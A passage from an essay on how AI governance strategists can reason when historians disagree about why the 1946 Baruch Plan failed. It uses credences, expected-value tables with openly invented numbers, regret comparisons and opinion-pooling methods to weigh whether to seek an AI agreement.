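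But the critics rely on historical premises too. Horowitz and Kahn contrast AI with a technology that depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", and *Silicon Sovereigns* describes nuclear energy in similar terms. Uranium turned out to be far more common than experts thought in 1946, when they held much the same view. Since then the main obstacle to making a bomb has been enriching uranium or producing plutonium, which takes large plants and skilled people. That makes nuclear technology somewhat more like advanced AI, with its expensive chips and data centres, than the contrast implies.

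The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) also rejects borrowed templates, arguing that AI improves too quickly, has too many uses and spreads too cheaply for rules designed for other dangerous technologies. It adds that people who work on AI governance lack even a shared vocabulary, with "AI safety" meaning at least four different things. It proposes an independent research institution that would spend years working out the basic ideas, citing RAND's role in nuclear strategy as support.

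## How should a strategist decide when historians disagree?

Some AI proposals, especially those about when to offer an agreement and how much to concede early, depend a good deal on what Stalin would have accepted in 1946. Historians may never settle that question, so a government can't postpone its decisions until they do. Instead of relying entirely on one historian, it can estimate roughly how likely each reading is and work out what each would mean for the choice.

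*Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for problems where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the relevant forces work, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome is worth. The paper was written for the World Bank about dams, sea walls and other investments that a changing climate might make useless. A dispute about why the Baruch Plan failed creates much the same difficulty, because historians are disagreeing about how rivals behave when one of them is ahead.

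The following procedure combines their approach with ordinary probability.

1. Write the historical premise as one sentence, including the cause if the advice depends on the cause. "The Baruch Plan failed" is too vague to support any advice. "The Baruch Plan failed because its terms favoured the United States" can support some.
2. List the serious readings. A reading is serious if historians who have worked with the documents defend it and if it has survived their critics' checks.
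3. Give each reading a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credences should add up to 1.
4. Work out what each reading implies for the choice. If they all favour the same option, stop and take it.
5. Add other cases, and decide how much the disputed one should count beside them.
6. Write down what evidence would change the answer, as Neustadt and May advised officials to do, before anyone goes looking for it.

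### How doubts compound

A historical premise is usually only the start of an argument. Suppose a strategist thinks the country leading in AI should offer its rival generous terms early, and argues as follows:

- Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan mainly because of the American terms.
- Better terms would have produced an agreement.
- Rivals generally accept good terms from a country that is ahead.
- The same will be true of AI.

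Suppose also that each premise is 70% likely, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. So someone who finds every premise fairly convincing should still expect at least one to be false. Research that made one premise 90% certain would raise that chance only to 31%. Revising the argument to need only three of the premises would raise it to 34%.

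This kind of multiplication is easy to abuse. During the 2016 American primaries, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a post criticising the statistician Nate Silver, who had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to pass and given him a 50% chance at each. By the time of the post, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

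Yudkowsky blames three mistakes for results like this. When people judge the later stages, they forget to assume that the earlier ones went well. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make anything look nearly impossible. Yudkowsky had also attacked a similar estimate by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages. He had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. That seems fair, because the multiplication is correct and the errors come from the numbers people put into it.

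The most likely mistake in reasoning from history is to overlook other reasons the conclusion could be true. The 24% is the chance that this argument is sound, but generous terms might be a good idea even if it isn't. If a strategist thinks there is a 30% chance of that when the argument fails, the conclusion is about 47% likely (24% plus 30% of the remaining 76%). The doubts about 1946 have weakened the case for generous terms but have not come close to refuting it.

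### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government is deciding whether to seek an AI agreement with its main rival. To use invented numbers, if success is worth 100 units and trying uses up 10, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10%.

An AI agreement's chance of success depends on why international control of atomic energy failed in 1946. If the situation ruled out agreement, AI negotiators probably face similar obstacles, and even a well-designed agreement has a 5% chance. If American terms were to blame, negotiators can offer better ones, and the chance is 30%. If Stalin would have refused any terms, the outcome depends largely on who governs the rival state today, and the chance is 15%.

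| Reading of the 1946 failure | Credence | Chance that a well-designed AI agreement succeeds | Value of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.5 | 5% | −5 |
| American terms | 0.3 | 30% | +20 |
| Stalin | 0.2 | 15% | +5 |
| Average, weighted by credence | | 14.5% | +4.5 |

The government in the example should try, even though it thinks the structural reading is the most likely of the three. If that reading is right, the government can expect to lose 5 units by trying, and someone certain of the reading would see only that loss. But if American terms were to blame, not trying would give up 20 units. Because that possible mistake is larger, trying is worth 4.5 units on average.

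The government would have to be quite sure of the structural reading before it stopped trying. If the other two readings keep their relative odds, it would stop at a credence of about 74%. This threshold is more useful than the 4.5, because two advisers who put the structural reading at 40% and 70% would both support trying and needn't settle their disagreement. What the government gives up by trying matters just as much. If it gave up 15 units, the same beliefs would rule out trying.

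### Adding other cases

So far the government has relied entirely on 1946, which is a lot to ask of one negotiation. Suppose it also looks at other attempts to control powerful technologies and concludes that they suggest a 12% chance of success. RAND's comparison of nuclear technology with the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering would help it find cases, though the government would have to make its own estimate of the success rate. The combined chance is then

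weight on 1946 × chance from 1946 + weight on the other cases × 12%.

Someone certain of the structural reading who puts 40% of the weight on 1946 gets a combined chance of 9.2% and should still not try. With 20% of the weight on 1946, the same person gets 10.6% and should try. The decision changes at a weight of about 29%. Two strategists who agree completely about Stalin, Baruch and Gromyko can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one of them thinks the episode is twice as relevant.

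It is hard to say how much weight a strategist should give 1946. If it were one of five equally relevant cases, it would get 20%. A strategist could give it more because the other cases involved weaker technologies or friendlier governments, but would have to justify doing so. People who know one episode well probably give it too much weight, and Khong's work on Vietnam suggests that they keep doing so even after someone points out how it differs from the present case.

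The estimate from other cases needs the same scrutiny. The combined chance is 13% with the credences in the table and 40% of the weight on 1946. It would fall to 10%, where trying is barely worthwhile, if the estimate from other cases were 7% instead of 12%.

### When is it worth paying for more history?

In the same example, learning which reading is right before deciding would be worth 2.5 units to the government. It would try under the American-terms and Stalin readings and do nothing under the structural one, for an average gain of 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 5, or 7 units. Trying without knowing already gives an average gain of 4.5. The difference comes entirely from avoiding a loss of 5 units in the half of cases where the structural reading is right.

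Evidence from other cases reduces the value of settling the dispute over 1946. If 1946 gets 40% of the weight, knowing which reading is correct is worth only 0.4 units. At 20%, it is worth nothing to the government, because the government should try under either reading.

No historian can promise certainty either. Suppose the government is relying on 1946 alone, and a study has an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion about the structural reading. That study would be worth 0.6 units. A study with a 70% chance would be worth nothing, because even a finding in favor of the structural reading would raise the government's credence only to 70%, and the government would keep trying unless its credence reached 74%.

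If 10 units stood for $10 million of diplomatic effort, the more reliable study would be worth about $600,000, enough to pay for several years of work by a historian who reads Russian. Most historical questions that matter to AI strategy would cost much less to answer, since somebody could check a quotation or compare two books in a week.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises funders to support research that reduces "decision-relevant uncertainty". For historical research, this means that the rival readings should favour different choices, researchers should have access to evidence that could distinguish between them, and the answer should arrive before the decision. A study of Stalin's motives in 1946 meets the first condition if strategists rely heavily on the Baruch Plan, but it may not meet the second, because the available cables reveal so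 little. A study of how governments have responded to small, reversible concessions might be a better use of the money, because it could draw on many negotiations and would also improve the estimate from other cases.

Overconfident people will undervalue all such research. Someone who puts the structural reading at 90% would not try, and would value knowing the right answer at 1.4 units instead of 2.5. Someone who is certain would value it at zero.

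### Choices that hold under several readings

Kalra and colleagues would probably object to starting the example with credences, because people who want a particular decision will argue for the credences that produce it. They describe the same problem in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, where everyone first has to agree on assumptions. One of their examples is a $20 billion system to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes. A standard calculation puts the benefit at $1.3 billion or $6 billion, depending on how much weight it gives the future. With other plausible assumptions about storms, damage and side effects, the benefit could be anywhere from $0.6 billion to $92 billion.

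They recommend starting with the options instead. Analysts test each option under many assumptions to find where it fails, before anyone tries to agree on what to do. The readings of 1946 can serve as the assumptions. People who favor different readings don't have to persuade each other if they can find an option acceptable to all of them.

One promising option is to take a small first step, such as opening one large data centre to foreign inspectors for six months, and to move to full negotiations only if the rival responds in kind. Suppose the step reduces the strategist's payoff by 2 units. A rival that would eventually agree responds in kind 80% of the time, and one that wouldn't agree does so 30% of the time, perhaps to see inside the data centre. The other invented numbers stay the same.

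| Option | Structural | American terms | Stalin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate at once | −5 | +20 | +5 | +4.5 |
| Take a small step first | −1.25 | +17.5 | +6.25 | +5.9 |

The small step is best on average, and it does fairly well whichever reading is right. A strategist who refuses to assign credences to the readings can compare regrets instead. An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best available result under the same reading. The largest regret is 20 for doing nothing, 5 for negotiating at once, and 2.5 for the small step, so a strategist who wanted to keep the largest regret as small as possible would also choose the small step.

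But if American terms were to blame, the small step is worth 2.5 units less than negotiating at once, because the government sometimes gives up on a rival that would have agreed. And if unwilling rivals responded to the step as often as willing ones, the government would lose 2 units and learn nothing.

Better ways to verify an AI agreement should also be useful under all three readings. They address the main obstacle in the structural reading, let a leading country make generous offers at less risk, and would still help willing countries if one government refused to join. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research because they are useful across many forecasts of AI. But an option that is useful under every reading of 1946 can still fail if it takes ten years to develop. The paper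 warns that many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

A plan can also change as evidence comes in. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, by Marchau, Walker and colleagues, presents five planning approaches, two with "adaptive" in their names. Kalra and colleagues describe a British example, the plan to protect the Thames estuary from flooding until 2100. Planners prepared several sets of defences and identified the sea levels at which they would switch between them. They will review the plan every five to ten years, or sooner if the sea rises faster than expected. An AI negotiator could likewise decide in advance which responses from a rival would justify a larger concession and which would end the attempt.

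### Where should the credences come from?

A strategist who wants better credences than a guess can ask several historians. Their answers are hard to combine, and Elkin and Pettigrew conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single method works for every purpose.

The simplest method is to average the historians' estimates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that plain averages often do better than more sophisticated methods, which can fit past data too closely. A common alternative, logarithmic pooling, averages the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. This gives more influence to an expert who thinks something is very unlikely, and it has typically done better than plain averaging on real data. Suppose one historian thinks better American terms had a 5% chance of working in 1946 and another thinks they had a 50% chance. The plain average is 27.5%, but logarithmic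 pooling gives about 19%.

The right way to combine historians' opinions also depends on whether they drew on the same evidence. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) favour a geometric average, a close relative of logarithmic pooling, when opinions rest on shared information, and multiplying the probabilities when they rest on private information. Suppose two historians are each 70% sure that Stalin would have refused any offer. If both have read the same cables, a strategist should stay at 70%, because the second opinion adds no new evidence. If each has found separate evidence, and the strategist would otherwise have put the chance of refusal at 50%, multiplying raises it to about 84%. Historians of the 1940s share most of their documents, so a strategist should usually stay closer to 70%.

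Strategists might also want to give better historians more influence. *Expert Elicitation* describes a method that gives experts more weight if they do well on questions from their field whose answers are already known. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reviews 33 professional studies, and the method beat equal weighting in all but one. However, that result comes from the same questions that set the weights, and a true test on new questions is rarely possible. Historians are hard to score this way because they have usually seen the known answers. One could ask them to predict what a closed file contains shortly before an archive opens it, but few files open at a convenient time.

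Sometimes it is better to keep the disagreement as a range. Elkin and Pettigrew describe methods that turn one opinion of 20% and another of 40% into a range from 20% to 40%. In the example, a 40% credence in the structural reading gives about a 16% chance of success, and a 70% credence gives about 11%, so the government should try in either case. If the range went up to 80%, the chance could be as low as 9%, and the disagreement would affect whether the government should try.

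The decision is harder when the consensus among historians has changed, as Walker's surveys of Hiroshima show it did between 1990 and 2005. It helps to find out why, because new documents are a better reason to adopt the new position than a change in the political mood. A strategist should also look at each claim separately, since Walker kept some of his 1990 conclusions and revised others.

Past shifts in historians' views justify less confidence in any current consensus. If about a quarter of similar consensus claims had turned out wrong within twenty years (another invented figure), a strategist would need special evidence to be more than 75% sure of the next one. It would be a mistake, though, to project past shifts forward, because a strategist who is 60% sure of a claim now and fully expects the evidence to make that 80% in ten years already has reason to be 80% sure.

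### Are such numbers spurious?

Many historians would dislike seeing a credence of 0.3 attached to an argument about American terms, because nobody measured that number and it may make a guess look like a finding. Some foreign policy analysts avoid numbers for the same reason.

Vague words can also mislead decision-makers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success in 1961, but told President Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance". The report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as good odds.

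Friedman and colleagues then tested whether precise numbers contain information that vaguer language loses. They took 888,328 forecasts of world events by 1,832 people, rounded them to imitate vaguer language, and measured the lost accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Rounding every forecast to one of two values, roughly "likely" or "unlikely", made the average score 31% worse. The loss was about 12% with three values and only 1% or 2% with seven, though with seven it was much larger for the best forecasters.

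This is good evidence for writing "about 15%" instead of "a fair chance", but it doesn't show that anyone can tell 14.5% from 15%. The forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average, and the forecasters could later check whether they were right. Friedman and colleagues expect judgements about the past to be easier than forecasts, but had no data on this. They may be right about questions such as whether a country had a secret weapons programme, but their claim is less convincing for what Stalin would have done with a better offer, because nobody can ever check the answer.

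So the numbers in a historical argument deserve less trust than those of a good forecaster. They are useful mainly because they make the argument easy to check. A critic who thinks a 30% chance of an agreement with better terms is too high can replace it with 20% and see that trying is still worth 1.5 units. The effect of changing "a reasonable prospect" to "some prospect" is much less clear.

### Does doubt favour inaction?

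People who oppose a policy often say that the evidence is too uncertain to act on. Kalra and colleagues observe that many people reluctant to address climate change have cited uncertainty as a reason to postpone action. A government could similarly cite a dispute among historians as a reason to do nothing about AI until the dispute ends.

But doing nothing also depends on a view of history. In the example, the government that does nothing is the one that feels sure about 1946, and doubt makes trying worthwhile. Doubt can also make trying less attractive. Someone certain that American terms were to blame would expect a net gain of 20 units from trying, and would give up as many as 30 to make the attempt. With the credences in the table, nobody should give up more than 14.5.

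Waiting makes sense when useful information is coming and the opportunity will still be there when it arrives. If the government in the example could learn the right reading just by waiting, it should wait unless the delay would reduce each chance of success by more than about a fifth. A delay that cut the best case from 30% to 23%, and the others in proportion, would outweigh the benefit of knowing the right reading. AI is developing quickly enough that a few years' delay could easily reduce the chances that much, although someone who accepts the structural reading might expect the chance of agreement to rise as the rival catches up.

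A cheap measure can sometimes preserve the chance to act later. Kalra and colleagues cite a study of Campeche, in Mexico, where planting mangroves would let the authorities put off an expensive sea wall until they needed it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that governments should have the resources to act early on AI and to expand what they do, and that they should change their rules quickly as conditions change. An AI regulator that has already hired inspectors can use the results of a historical study much sooner than one that must first ask for a budget.

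### "Historians disagree" as an excuse

Strategists can easily use a dispute among historians to dismiss unwelcome evidence. A strategist who dislikes the lesson about concessions drawn from the Baruch Plan can set it aside as contested, while quoting an equally contested account of Hiroshima without mentioning the dispute.

A strategist does best to ask which historians disagree, about what, and on what evidence. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted a smaller bargain, but they agree that the American plan let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. Strategists can still rely on agreed facts like this one when the cause is in dispute. Some claims deserve no credence, so a strategist shouldn't assign a 20% probability to the discredited story of Roosevelt's slip of the tongue for the sake of balance.

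Selective doubt is easier to catch when strategists write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. A strategist who rejects the American-terms reading could write, for example, that a cable showing Stalin was willing to trade inspections for a pause in American bomb production would raise their credence in that reading from 0.1 to 0.5. If such a cable turned up and the strategist found new reasons to doubt it, colleagues could point to the earlier note.

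Dismissing the Baruch Plan also influences the decision, because it gives all the weight to the other cases. In the example, those cases suggest a 12% chance of success, which is high enough that the government should try. A strategist who was certain of the structural reading and wanted to avoid negotiations would need to give the Baruch Plan at least 29% of the weight to support that choice.
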